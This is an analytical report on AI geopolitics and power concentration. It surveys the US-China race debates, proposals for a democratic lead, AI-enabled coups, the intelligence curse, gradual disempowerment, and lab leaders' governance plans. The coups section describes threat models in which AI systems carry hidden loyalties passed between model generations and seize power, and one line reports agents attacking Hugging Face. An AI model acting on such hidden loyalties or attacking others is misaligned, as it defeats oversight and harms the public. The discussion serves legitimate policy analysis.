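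American forces are already short of some of these things. *The Arsenal of Democracy* (Freymann and Halem, 2025) judged that the United States could still defeat China's military, but by an increasingly thin margin. Freymann and Halem thought it lacked the defence industry, logistics and coordination with allies to carry out its own plans fully. Aschenbrenner answers that AI will automate factories too, so the leader will soon outproduce everyone. He may be right in the long run, but a rival could catch up or attack while the factories are being built.

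Nuclear weapons are another obstacle. Aschenbrenner thinks a military with superintelligence could probably find hidden submarines, sabotage launchers with tiny drones and build thousands of interceptors for every missile. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), says only that he cannot be confident nuclear deterrence would hold, and that the stakes are too high to rely on it. If deterrence does hold, the leader in AI could become much richer and stronger than China but could not conquer it without risking its own cities.

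### Whether someone has to lead

Aschenbrenner thinks an AI treaty would break down because countries would gain too much by cheating. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union could agree to cut their arsenals because each kept thousands of warheads, so a few secret extra ones would have changed little. A ban on superintelligence would be more like a ban on all nuclear weapons, since the first country to break it could overpower the rest. A government that took AI seriously enough to want such a treaty would also understand the incentive to cheat.

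Other hawks object to the idea of arms control for AI. A paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP) argues that AI is a general-purpose industry, which governments cannot count and cap like a class of weapons. Multilateralists can reply that inspectors could count chips and large data centres, even if they could not count everything people do with AI.

If no treaty is possible, the United States and China might remain roughly equal. Amodei fears that this would leave several autocratic blocs, each using AI to repress its own people and none strong enough to bring down another. That is a serious worry for the people in those blocs, but an American lead would help them only if the United States used it to interfere in other countries, which would give those governments a strong reason to resist that lead.

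The case that AI would make dictatorship worse is stronger. Dictators have always needed soldiers and police officers, who can refuse an order or join a revolt, whereas a robot army might obey one person perfectly. Aschenbrenner says nobody knows what the right values are, so he bases his argument on societies' need to keep the ability to experiment and correct their mistakes, not on democracies having the right values. Bostrom worried in 2005 that nobody could correct a bad singleton, and the same worry applies to a democratic government that gains unlimited power.

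### Chips, secrets and the size of the lead

Aschenbrenner and Amodei disagree about what China lacks. In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought China could already make good enough chips, though they cost two to three times as much for the same performance. He expected electricity to be the main constraint on the largest data centres, and in a decade China had added generating capacity about equal to the United States' total. He thought America's real advantage was in algorithms, but that Chinese spies could easily steal them. So he wanted the labs to tighten their security at once.

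Amodei treats chips as the top priority. In January 2025, he and Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, called for strong export controls in *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025), published in The Wall Street Journal. Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra took the same position before the Senate that December, describing advanced chips and the tools to make them as the most significant factor that the United States could control (Chhabra, 2025).

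DeepSeek released R1 despite the controls, which seemed to challenge this view. In CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, recorded a couple of months later, Amodei said R1 worried him. But he said the cost of reaching a given level of capability was falling about fourfold each year anyway, while companies were spending about ten times more each year to reach new levels.

On those figures, a model that costs $1 billion today would cost about $16 million to match in three years. Export controls therefore cannot keep any particular capability from China for long, but they can delay its access to the newest ones. Amodei argues that this makes the controls more important, because a billion dollars' worth of chips buys a better model each year. His argument holds only if having the newest model matters much more than having the previous year's.

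In May 2026 Anthropic said that democracies had a substantial lead in computing power but acknowledged that Chinese models were not far behind. Supporters of controls blame the narrow gap on smuggled chips and distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers. In September, American security agencies accused Chinese developers of malicious distillation. China's commerce ministry called the charge groundless and said that many AI companies use the technique, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

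### Three plans for winning

Aschenbrenner expected some form of American government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because he thought no start-up could handle superintelligence. The United States would lead an alliance of democracies. Once it was clearly going to win, it would offer China and other adversaries a share of AI's peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in their affairs, in return for accepting limits on dangerous AI.

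Amodei set out his version in *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024 and called it the entente strategy, a term from the RAND Corporation, a research institute. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build AI quickly and slow its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and share AI's benefits with a growing number of countries in exchange for their support. Eventually, even its worst adversaries would be better off if they stopped competing and accepted the same offer. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies would keep the position they held at the end of the Cold War.

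The third plan came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In November 2024 it recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to race to AGI and acquire it. Congress would give the government authority to sign long-term contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the Pentagon would give AI supplies its highest priority rating. The commission did not specify in its recommendation who would control the AGI or what the United States would do with it.

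| Plan | Leader among states | Who builds the AI | Offer to rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | An American-led alliance | One government project working with the labs | Noninterference and shared benefits once the United States is sure to win |
| Amodei's entente | A coalition of democracies | Several companies | Shared benefits if they stop competing |
| The commission | The United States | Companies with government contracts | None stated |

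Aschenbrenner's plan is unipolar among states, if the alliance counts as one actor, and probably among developers too. The entente is unipolar among blocs but leaves several companies and several governments, which might restrain one another. The commission's programme would be unipolar only if AGI gave its first owner a decisive strategic advantage. It could involve many companies, and it left open whether they would keep competing. None of the three plans specifies how many AI systems there would be. Opponents of concentrated power have since debated whether the West should have a single project.

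The offers to Beijing also differ more than they appear to. Aschenbrenner would promise not to interfere. In January 2026 Amodei wanted democracies to use AI in their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", and raised the possibility that no autocracy would be acceptable in an age of powerful AI. Chinese leaders who took that seriously could not consider surrender safe, however generous the economic terms.

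### The risk that a rival strikes first

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that a bid for dominance would provoke attacks. Wang was a surprising co-author. The day after attending Trump's inauguration that January, he had taken out a full-page advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

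Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think a country could not hide a crash programme to build superintelligence, because it would need huge data centres. Rivals who feared permanent defeat could bribe insiders, hack the project or, as a last resort, bomb it. The three call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They want governments to make it more stable by placing data centres far from cities, agreeing on what counts as a threatening project and allowing inspections. This would keep power divided among several states. They also want chip controls to keep the same technology from terrorists and other dangerous groups.

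The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, doubted that states would act. Each side would have to believe that the other took superintelligence seriously, would try to stop it, and would either succeed or start an all-out war. North Korea built nuclear weapons because it correctly judged that nobody would go that far to prevent it. Knowing when to act would also be much harder with AI than with a bomb, and he was unsure what a few months of delay would achieve.

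That last point depends on the size of the lead. If each successful act of sabotage sets the leader back three months, one would erase a three-month lead, but it would take eight to erase a two-year lead. A large lead therefore protects a country against minor sabotage, but it also gives a desperate rival more reason to consider a missile attack.

Aschenbrenner acknowledged this danger, writing that the incentives for first strikes would be "tremendous" in the early period of superintelligence, before anyone had a lasting lead. His proposed deal would come only after the United States was sure to win, which is too late to remove those incentives. Bauschard cites a warning from the research group FP Analytics that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if it thought American companies were close to AGI. Supporters of a lead can answer that a Chinese bid for the lead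 would create the same danger for the United States. But they would need to offer China credible assurances before the outcome was clear, which is difficult for an entente that aims at military superiority.

### Racing in order to slow down

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to have a two-year lead so that it can "cash in" part of it, for instance by stopping for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, which a two-month lead would not allow. Amodei made a similar argument to ChinaTalk when asked how export controls fitted with his warnings about a race. He mainly feared that if the two countries were level at every stage, neither would have a reason to hold back.

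This is a good answer to people who think export controls must make the race worse. But the leader has to be willing to stop. A government that has raced for years will have told its voters and investors that every month counts, and it cannot be sure how far behind its rival is. Several American companies are also racing one another, so a company that pauses may lose its place without slowing the country down.

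The physicist Max Tegmark rejects the plan more completely. In *The AGI Entente Delusion* (2024), he argued that it went against America's own security interests because developers were much closer to building AGI than to controlling it. If he is right, the winner of the race would lose control of what it had built, and a lead of a few months would make little difference. Aschenbrenner and Amodei think the alignment problem is hard but solvable with some extra time.

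In the talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who worked on AI policy, distinguished ordinary economic and military competition with China from a race towards superintelligence that sets all of humanity against its own creations. In congressional testimony in June 2025, Beall (2025) said that America should win the competition with China but that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived". He was open to narrow talks with Beijing and perhaps a treaty, if the two sides could verify it. The two contests are hard to separate, however, because the same chips and research serve both, so a country that pushes hard in one also moves ahead in the other.

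### Autocracy, aggression and decay

A writer in Current Affairs, a left-wing American magazine, replied that Amodei had confused autocracy with aggression. A government can be autocratic at home without threatening other countries, the writer argued, and Americans should judge whom to fear by whether a state is aggressive. By that standard, the writer thought the United States under its present leader a strange choice of guardian, since it had just invaded one country and was trying to starve another into submission.

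The distinction is fair. Amodei says that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of the Chinese Communist Party's AI, which is a reason for concern about China but not evidence that it would attack anyone. Supporters of a lead point to Beijing's stated aim of taking Taiwan and its export of surveillance technology. They can also argue that past restraint is weak evidence of future restraint, because a state may become more aggressive once AI makes conquest easy. But that argument applies to every state that might gain such an advantage.

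Amodei accepts part of that. In a list of the actors he fears most, he put the Chinese Communist Party first and democracies with advanced AI second, ahead of other non-democratic countries and of AI companies, including his own. Democracies have safeguards against turning their armies on their own people, but many of these work because a government needs thousands of people to cooperate, and with AI it might need only a handful. He wants an absolute ban on using AI for mass surveillance or propaganda at home, and great caution over autonomous weapons.

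A company cannot enforce limits like these on its own government, as Anthropic found in its dispute with the Pentagon. Courts, legislatures and allied governments would have to do most of the enforcing, and the government of a declining democracy might ignore all three.

The risk that the leading democracy turns authoritarian grows the longer its lead lasts. If the chance is 1% each year, the total risk is about 5% over five years and about 39% over 50. This makes a temporary lead used to reach a stable agreement much easier to justify than a permanent one, or "eternal 1991." A coalition whose members could restrain the United States would lower the risk, but Amodei has not explained in any detail how they would do it.

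### How Amodei's argument changed

In a January 2025 essay on DeepSeek, Amodei said well-enforced export controls would largely determine whether the world became unipolar or bipolar, counting the United States and its allies as one power. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China’s Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* reported that he wanted to stop China from taking "a commanding lead on the global stage". He thought an American lead might be temporary, but that AI's ability to build better AI could make it last. After the Paris AI summit a few weeks later, Anthropic said the need for democracies to keep the lead should be central to the next summit.

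A year later, *The Adolescence of Technology* compared selling AI chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Amodei called stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable" because authoritarian countries would carry on. He did think democracies could slow down slightly if chip controls held China back for a few years, using some of that time to build AI more carefully.

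By September he was asking for much more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on the whole industry to slow down, after AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. His view of China hardly changed. He wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world", because Chinese projects would neglect alignment and could use AI-driven drones to dominate democracies. He told CBS News the same month that he had "a hawkish position on China", according to Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*.

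Amodei had cited the lead mainly as a reason to keep going, but he now treated it as a limit on how far democracies could slow down. As Bauschard explains, Amodei thinks they can slow only by the amount of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

That limit is tight. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, but the best open Chinese models are only roughly three months behind the public frontier. The true lead may be longer, because American labs have stronger unreleased models. Chinese developers who rely on distillation would also slow down when the American models stopped improving. But unless one of these effects is large, Amodei's slowdown needs either a much wider lead or China's agreement.

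Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that Amodei wants Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to foreign data centres. He believes these measures could widen the American lead significantly over the next three to five years. He also says that slowing AI worldwide will require cooperation with China.

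### Replies from China and Singapore

Chinese critics attacked this combination. In Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), technology policy commentator Xiang Ligang called it contradictory to ask for China's cooperation while trying to hold China back. The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI as ‘Cold War’* (2026) reported that an editorial in the same state-run newspaper called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun was milder, saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance.

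Pressure and negotiation can go together. Salib, who proposes trading "throttling for pacing," would offer to stop the pressure in return for a deal. Amodei, however, wants to widen the lead during the years he thinks will matter most, so it is hard to see what he would offer China. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute raised this problem with ABC News, asking what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if the United States was also restricting China's access to computing power.

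Other Chinese replies concerned Amodei's motives. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told Global Times that Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from cheaper Chinese open models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, said that describing AI as decisive for national security turns an AI company into "strategic infrastructure" and raises its value. Anthropic does have these interests, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. But it had also stopped serving Chinese-owned companies a year earlier and lost customers as a result.

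Some Chinese officials share at least part of Amodei's worry about AI itself. ABC News noted that the head of the Ministry of State Security recently called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. The two governments might be able to discuss those risks even if they never agree about chips.

Lorenzo Falcucci, a freelance policy adviser in Singapore, accepted that Amodei's case for export controls might be sound but thought Amodei's language would defeat its purpose. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), he wrote that China was unlikely to negotiate after Amodei had called it a "grave danger". He cited a study in which describing an adversary negatively made the public less willing to cooperate with it against a common threat. Falcucci suggested starting from what both countries stand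 to lose, as American and Soviet negotiators did in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. When those talks began in 1969, each side could already destroy the other, whereas supporters of a democratic lead hope to negotiate an agreement from clear superiority.

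## Opponents of concentrated power, from 2024

Safety researchers have mostly worked on keeping AI under human control. If they succeed, a very capable AI will do what its controllers want, and only a few people may control it. That possibility became harder to ignore in 2024, when Aschenbrenner predicted a government AGI project and a congressional commission recommended racing to build AGI.

By 2025, some researchers saw rule by a few people as a danger comparable to losing control of AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) listed power concentration and value lock-in as separate challenges alongside AI takeover.

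People in this camp think power is already unevenly spread. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. But more than two billion people live in electoral democracies, and no company earns even 1% of the world's GDP. The camp fears that AI could eliminate this limited spread of power, and that the people who gained from this would use AI to stay in charge. 80,000 Hours knows of only a few dozen people working on the problem.

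### One Western project or several

In a December 2024 note for Forethought, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson considered whether the West should merge its AGI projects or keep them separate, comparing the two options on racing, security and power.

A merger would stop Western companies from racing one another, although regulation might slow them down without a merger. Merging would also end some useful rivalry, since competing labs have reasons to look for faults in one another's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

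The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling Western chips should speed up development, and a bigger lead would let the United States slow down at the most dangerous stage. But China might respond by merging its own projects, or try to hold the Americans back by blockading Taiwan. Suppose the United States is six months ahead, pooling chips speeds it up by four months, and the extra bureaucracy slows it by one. If China's merger speeds it up by three months, the American lead is still six months. A government that had merged its labs to beat China might also find a pause harder to defend.

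A single project would have fewer systems to protect and could draw on the government's best defences. It would also be a very valuable target, so spies would probably attack it sooner and with more resources. Hadshar and Davidson therefore think a merger would do more to stop weaker groups from getting stolen models than to stop China, which has the skill to steal them and would have even more reason to try.

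They are more confident that a merger would concentrate power. No other Western project would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose misconduct. Without competitors, the merged project would have less reason to sell its best models, so everyone outside it would have to use weaker AI. The project would probably also work more closely with the government, since a president with limited time can oversee one project more closely than five.

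They tentatively conclude that merging would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power. They say they could be wrong if only a merged project can be made secure, if regulators fail to restrain competing companies, or if China has too few chips to answer a merger with one of its own. The last possibility has some support, although Chinese developers have stayed within months of the American frontier despite their shortage of chips.

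Hadshar and Davidson think good design matters more than the number of projects. A merged project could do only the initial training and safety testing, then share models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. Alternatively, projects could stay separate but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. Both designs put one body in charge of the most dangerous step and leave much of the rest to competition.

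Fear of concentrated power can also lead to the opposite policy, nationalisation. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues that a technology he compares to a weapon of mass destruction cannot be left to oligarchs. Nationalisation would transfer control from them to an executive branch that already commands the armed forces. Whether that is an improvement depends on how well courts, legislators and voters can restrain a president who controls advanced AI.

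### Why coups have needed so many people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) starts from the fact that rulers depend on other people, which Aschenbrenner had also noticed about dictatorships. Rulers need soldiers, officials to carry out their policies and workers to keep the economy running, and any of these people can refuse, stall or warn somebody.

A simple calculation shows how much protection this gives. If a plot needs 100 people and each has an independent 5% chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is

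0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6%.

If the plot needs only five people, the chance is about 77%. Real conspirators choose one another carefully, so their decisions are not independent, but a plot that needs fewer people still has a better chance. Replacing the other 95 people with obedient machines would remove most of the protection without changing any law.

Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways in which AI could do this:

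- **Open loyalty.** A head of state could push for military and government AI to put the leader's orders above the law. If AI also did most of the work in the economy, strikes would lose much of their force.
- **Secret loyalty.** An AI system could appear to serve the public while really serving one person. The authors worry most about the leaders of AI projects, because once AI does the research, each generation of systems could pass a hidden loyalty on to the next without any employee knowing.
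- **Exclusive access.** A few officials or executives could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use its advice and technical skill to gain power until nobody could resist them.

Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, explains how exclusive access might arise from today's close competition. The leading companies are within a few months of one another, so their products are fairly interchangeable. If AI greatly accelerates AI research, a lead of a few months could give one company vastly better systems than the rest. The public might then have to rely on that company's AI for protection against the company itself. Keeping several labs level would help, but Cotra points out that a closer race leaves less time for alignment work and that precise parity would be hard to arrange.

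An AI-enabled coup involves nearly the same steps as an AI takeover. In both, people build superhuman AI and the AI seizes power, for itself or for the small group that controls it. Tests for hidden goals therefore help against both. In the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, a commenter argued that a coup attempt by humans could also turn into an AI takeover, because anyone who relied on AI to seize a country would have to trust it with enormous power and could not easily use other people to keep it in check.

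### The engineers a dictator would still need

The political scientist Seva Gunitsky doubts that rulers can dispense with helpers so easily. In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026), which summarises an article he wrote with the security expert Bruce Schneier, he accepts that AI tempts autocrats because capable subordinates are often the most dangerous ones. But AI systems need engineers to maintain and retrain them, and a ruler usually cannot judge their work. Gunitsky and Schneier call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the Roman guards who protected emperors but eventually auctioned the throne. The engineers could, for instance, delay a warning or change which threats the ruler sees.

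Most autocracies would also have to rent their AI from abroad. OpenAI and Oracle will operate the giant data centre central to the United Arab Emirates' plans. In June 2026 an American export-control order barred all foreigners from using Anthropic's two most advanced models. Anthropic complied by switching them off for every customer until the government lifted the order on 30 June.

Officials can resist automation as well. A Chinese system called Zero Trust compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to abandon it in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) also argues that AI has inherent weaknesses as a tool of repression.

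This is good evidence that recent AI could not sustain a fully automated dictatorship. It is weaker evidence about systems that could maintain themselves, and Gunitsky limits his claim to the foreseeable future. Dependence on foreign suppliers also restrains a Gulf monarch much more than it would an American president or the head of an American lab. And if a ruler needs 50 engineers instead of the 500,000 soldiers earlier rulers needed, far fewer people have to stay loyal.

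### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argued in *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series from April 2025, that ordinary people can lose their influence without anyone staging a coup. An earlier essay by Drago with the same title compared AGI with coal and oil, and contrasted it with tools like the plough and the computer, which made human work more productive. Drago thought AGI would be a resource that only very wealthy organisations could obtain, and that it would replace human work as the fuel of the economy.

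Some countries with great natural wealth tend to serve their citizens badly, which economists call the "resource curse." A government that lives on oil revenue depends less on its citizens' taxes, so it has less reason to make them productive or listen to them. This can happen even when the resource doesn't dominate the economy. In 1900, nitrate and iodine brought in about half of Chile's government revenue but made up only 14% of its GDP.

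In an invented example, a government spends $100 on a child's schooling, which raises the child's later earnings by $400. At a tax rate of 30%, the government gets back $120, a gain of $20. Once AI can do most jobs, the same schooling raises earnings by only $100 and brings in $30 in tax. The government now loses $70, so it will pay for the schooling only if it cares about the child or has to answer to people who do. Companies' incentives change in a similar way when they no longer need trained workers or well-paid customers.

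In a democracy, voters can demand schools even if the schools don't pay for themselves. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found its largest oil fields, and it saves much of the revenue in a public fund. This suggests that a country can avoid the resource curse if it has strong institutions before the money arrives. But Norway still needed teachers, soldiers and taxpayers after it found oil. AGI might replace all of them, and it is less clear that voting rights would last if the state no longer needed people's work or taxes.

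Power could shift away from most people even if dozens of AI companies competed. *Extreme power concentration*, a 2026 LessWrong post with the same title as the 80,000 Hours article, puts labour's share of GDP at about 55%. If AI replaces labour, much of that income will go to the owners of capital, a smaller group. Price competition might move profits from the labs to chipmakers or to businesses that use AI, but the owners of capital own those companies too.

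Other economists are less certain. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, treats the collapse of democratic institutions as an unlikely but very serious risk, and thinks AI might instead bring abundance and unprecedented freedom. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, suggests that cheap AI could help citizens check politicians' claims against the evidence and their past statements. That would make it easier to hold politicians to account, if voters could still remove them.

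### Losing influence without a plotter

In the intelligence curse, the people who own or control AI still benefit. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how even those people could lose control. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well partly because these systems could not work without people. If AI does the work better, that dependence disappears, and people could lose power even if no person or AI seeks it.

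A bank might still have people approve every large loan while a competitor lets AI decide, makes better loans and answers customers in seconds. The bank either lets AI decide too or loses business. If it switches, after a few years its managers no longer understand the decisions well enough to question them. The same happens in other companies and in government departments. Each manager has made a sensible choice, but together they have caused a handover, in which AI systems make society's important decisions.

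Governments could try to stop this, but the pressures reinforce one another. Companies that grow rich by using AI can spend more on lobbying and on turning public opinion against limits. A state that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI profits has less reason to protect workers. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could become practically irreversible and so amount to an existential catastrophe.

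This argument poses a problem for people who want to prevent tyranny by keeping AI multipolar. Thousands of AI-run companies and dozens of AI-run states could compete, and people might still have no influence over any of them. People would have lost power without it concentrating in a few hands. Splitting up a monopoly would not prevent this, and fiercer competition could speed it up.

*New 80k problem profile*, Hadshar's post introducing the 80,000 Hours article, describes disagreement within the camp over whether deliberate power grabs or economic forces matter more, and whether heads of companies or heads of state are the greater threat. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi of 80,000 Hours, recorded in December 2025, Hadshar considered the objection that almost everyone would lose from extreme concentration and so would have reason to resist it. This objection is a strong reply to the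 fear of an open coup, but a weaker one to the fear of a gradual change in which each step benefits the person who takes it and nobody can say when to start resisting.

### What the 23% estimate rests on

Forethought's newsletter published a set of probabilities in November 2026. In *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong writer put the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that developers solve alignment, so that AI reliably does what its controllers intend.

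Most of the risk involves presidents, prime ministers or dictators. The two most likely routes are an autocracy pulling ahead of the democracies in AI and a democracy's elected leader joining forces with a top AI company. Routes led only by company heads make up about 8 of the 23 percentage points. As in Forethought's earlier argument about governments and AI companies, a company's own government would probably notice the company's growing power and could stop it.

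By that reasoning, some separation between companies and governments is valuable. A government can restrain a lab and a lab can refuse a government, but neither check works if their leaders are partners. Merging the labs into a national project might therefore reduce the danger from company heads but make it easier for them to ally with a head of government.

The numbers rest mostly on judgement, because the writer combined gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs were also gut estimates, for narrower questions. Splitting the question up this way can make the reasoning easier to criticise, but small changes in the inputs can change the result a lot. For instance, if a route to power needs three things to happen, and a forecaster gives each a 60% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the route has a probability of about 22%. At 50% each, it would be 12.5%, and at 70%, about 34%.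 Few people can reliably tell a 60% chance from a 70% one when nothing similar has happened before, so the published ranges are wide.

The 23% also applies only if both assumptions are true. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of that would get 11.5% from these scenarios. To estimate the overall chance of such an outcome, they would have to add the chance that it happens in futures where alignment is only partly solved.

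Forecasters also have to judge whether anyone would resist in time. *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment*, another 2026 LessWrong post, argues that ordinary business incentives concentrate power even without misaligned AI or bad actors. It adds that political institutions may be too slow, or too easily captured, to stop the process before it sustains itself. A forecaster who accepts this should put the risk higher than one who expects governments to step in.

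### Which checks would work

Proposals to prevent extreme concentration of power fall roughly into four groups: dividing authority, auditing how AI models behave, sharing access to them and spreading their ownership. How well each works depends partly on whether there is one AI project, several competing ones or widespread open-weight models.

| Remedy | One project | Several projects | Open weights |
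|---|---|---|---|
| Separated powers | Several bodies can share control, but all of them depend on the same AI | Each branch of government can use a different supplier | Each branch can run its own copy |
| Audited behaviour | Auditors have one developer to inspect, but no rival to compare it with | Rivals can help find faults, but auditors must cover every lab | Anyone can inspect a model, and anyone can retrain it afterwards |
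| Shared access | Depends on rules the project might abandon | Competition encourages sales, though labs may keep their best models private | Strong for published models |
| Dispersed ownership | Spreads profits, but one board or government still decides | Spreads profits and leaves several boards | Does not spread ownership of the hardware |

**Separated powers.** The LessWrong post *Extreme power concentration* observes that democracies have prevented coups mainly through legitimacy, professional norms and the number of people who can block a decision. These safeguards all depend on a plotter needing other people's cooperation, so the post recommends that AI systems require several parties to authorise important actions. *Liberty by Design* adds that legislatures and courts will need their own AI, because officials working at human speed could not oversee an executive branch run with superintelligence.

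If there were only one project, the court's AI and the president's AI would come from the same developer, and a secret loyalty in the original model could compromise both. Davidson and colleagues therefore want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, which requires more than one project.

Cotra would require companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, and to have internal controls that stop a chief executive from secretly training them otherwise. An outside body would have to check that companies comply. Under the White House Accord, auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, and no public authority receives their reports, as Görgen objected. This might catch a rogue employee, but it protects much less against a chief executive whom the board supports. Open weights make models easier to inspect but make the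 requirement harder to enforce, because users can undo the training to obey the law along with a model's other safeguards.

**Shared access.** Cotra also proposes requiring companies to sell any model they use internally to anyone who wants to buy it. A company could then no longer keep a far better model for itself. The rule would give competitors better tools, but it would also force a company with a dangerous model to either sell it or stop using it.

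*Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding flaws in software. It warns that when competitors and open models gain similar abilities, smaller groups will be able to cause political disruption at a critical moment. Sharing access therefore protects against a lab or government that is far ahead, but it increases the danger from small groups that are far behind. Davidson and colleagues want frontier systems shared with multiple stakeholders, which could mean giving access to courts, legislators and independent experts but not to everyone. Someone would still have to choose these stakeholders, and if there were only one AI project, the people running it might choose who watches them.

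**Dispersed ownership.** Wide share ownership, as in Bostrom's investment proposal, would help most against the intelligence curse, because people who lost their wages would still have an income from AI. It would help less against a coup, because shareholders may have few votes and even a majority of them has no authority over an army. A government that no longer needed its citizens might also tax away or confiscate their shares, so this remedy depends on the others to protect property rights.

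Open weights widen access to AI, as their advocates argue, but the hardware remains concentrated in a few companies. *Extreme power concentration* notes that running AI on a large scale still depends on Nvidia's chips, TSMC's factories, ASML's chipmaking machines and the largest cloud companies' data centres.

Guarding against gradual disempowerment requires different protections, because it can happen even when authority, access and ownership are widely spread. The same LessWrong post proposes keeping people "load-bearing" in the most important institutions, so that those institutions cannot function without them. For example, a law might require that judges be human, or that human officers agree before the army acts. Such rules would slow these institutions down and cost money, and a country that adopted them alone could fall behind others that did not. Governments might have to agree on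 them internationally, even if each country kept its own AI projects.

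## What lab leaders have said about who should control superintelligence, 2023 to 2026

A few executives already hold much of the power these critics worry about, and they have published their own ideas about who should control superintelligence. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have said more than Demis Hassabis, Elon Musk or Mark Zuckerberg. By late 2026, Altman and Amodei were both asking for things they had not stressed, or had rejected, a few years earlier.

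### Altman's inspectorate and his coalition

In May 2023, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA", with authority over every AI project above a certain level of capability or computing power. The agency could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Companies and open-source developers working below that level would need no licence.

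They mentioned two other ways to coordinate. Major governments could create a joint project that absorbed many existing labs, or developers could agree to limit how much AI capability grew each year. They argued against trying to stop superintelligence altogether, because that would take something like a global surveillance regime and might still fail.

In July 2024 Altman described control of AI as a contest between countries, writing in The Washington Post that either the United States and its allies would spread AI's benefits widely, or authoritarian governments would use AI to expand their power. "There is no third option," he added. Axios (2024) reported that he wanted a "U.S.-led global coalition". He still mentioned an agency like the IAEA, but only as one possible model. Such an agency would need China as a member, whereas he wanted the coalition to stay ahead of China. The agency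 would also have treated OpenAI as a possible danger, while the coalition would treat it as a national asset.

By April 2026, Altman had written in OpenAI's principles that either a handful of companies would hold power in the future or people would hold it in a decentralised way, and that he thought the second was "much better". He wanted democratic processes to settle the key decisions about AI, though he didn't propose any. He expected that OpenAI might sometimes have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience". OpenAI is one of the companies he was warning about, and it decides what ChatGPT will do for the more than 1.2 billion people who use it each week.

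### The three endgames

In mid-October 2026, Altman told OpenAI's employees about three proposals for developing AI safely. The Information reported the story first, in *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, and other outlets summarized it more fully.

| Path | What would happen | Frontier developers left | Who would have the last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agency like the IAEA | An international body enforces safety standards at every frontier lab | As many as now | Governments, through the agency |
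| The "Demis plan" | The main labs merge or pool their work in a consortium like CERN, which supplies models to member countries | One | The consortium's members |
| The "Eliezer plan" | One company builds AI that improves itself, grows very rich and deprives every rival of computing power | One | That company |

Altman favoured the agency. He said that in the last scenario, the winning company would "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips that train and run AI. "Obviously I think that one's terrible," he added, according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026). He also said that OpenAI must not lose ground to its competitors.

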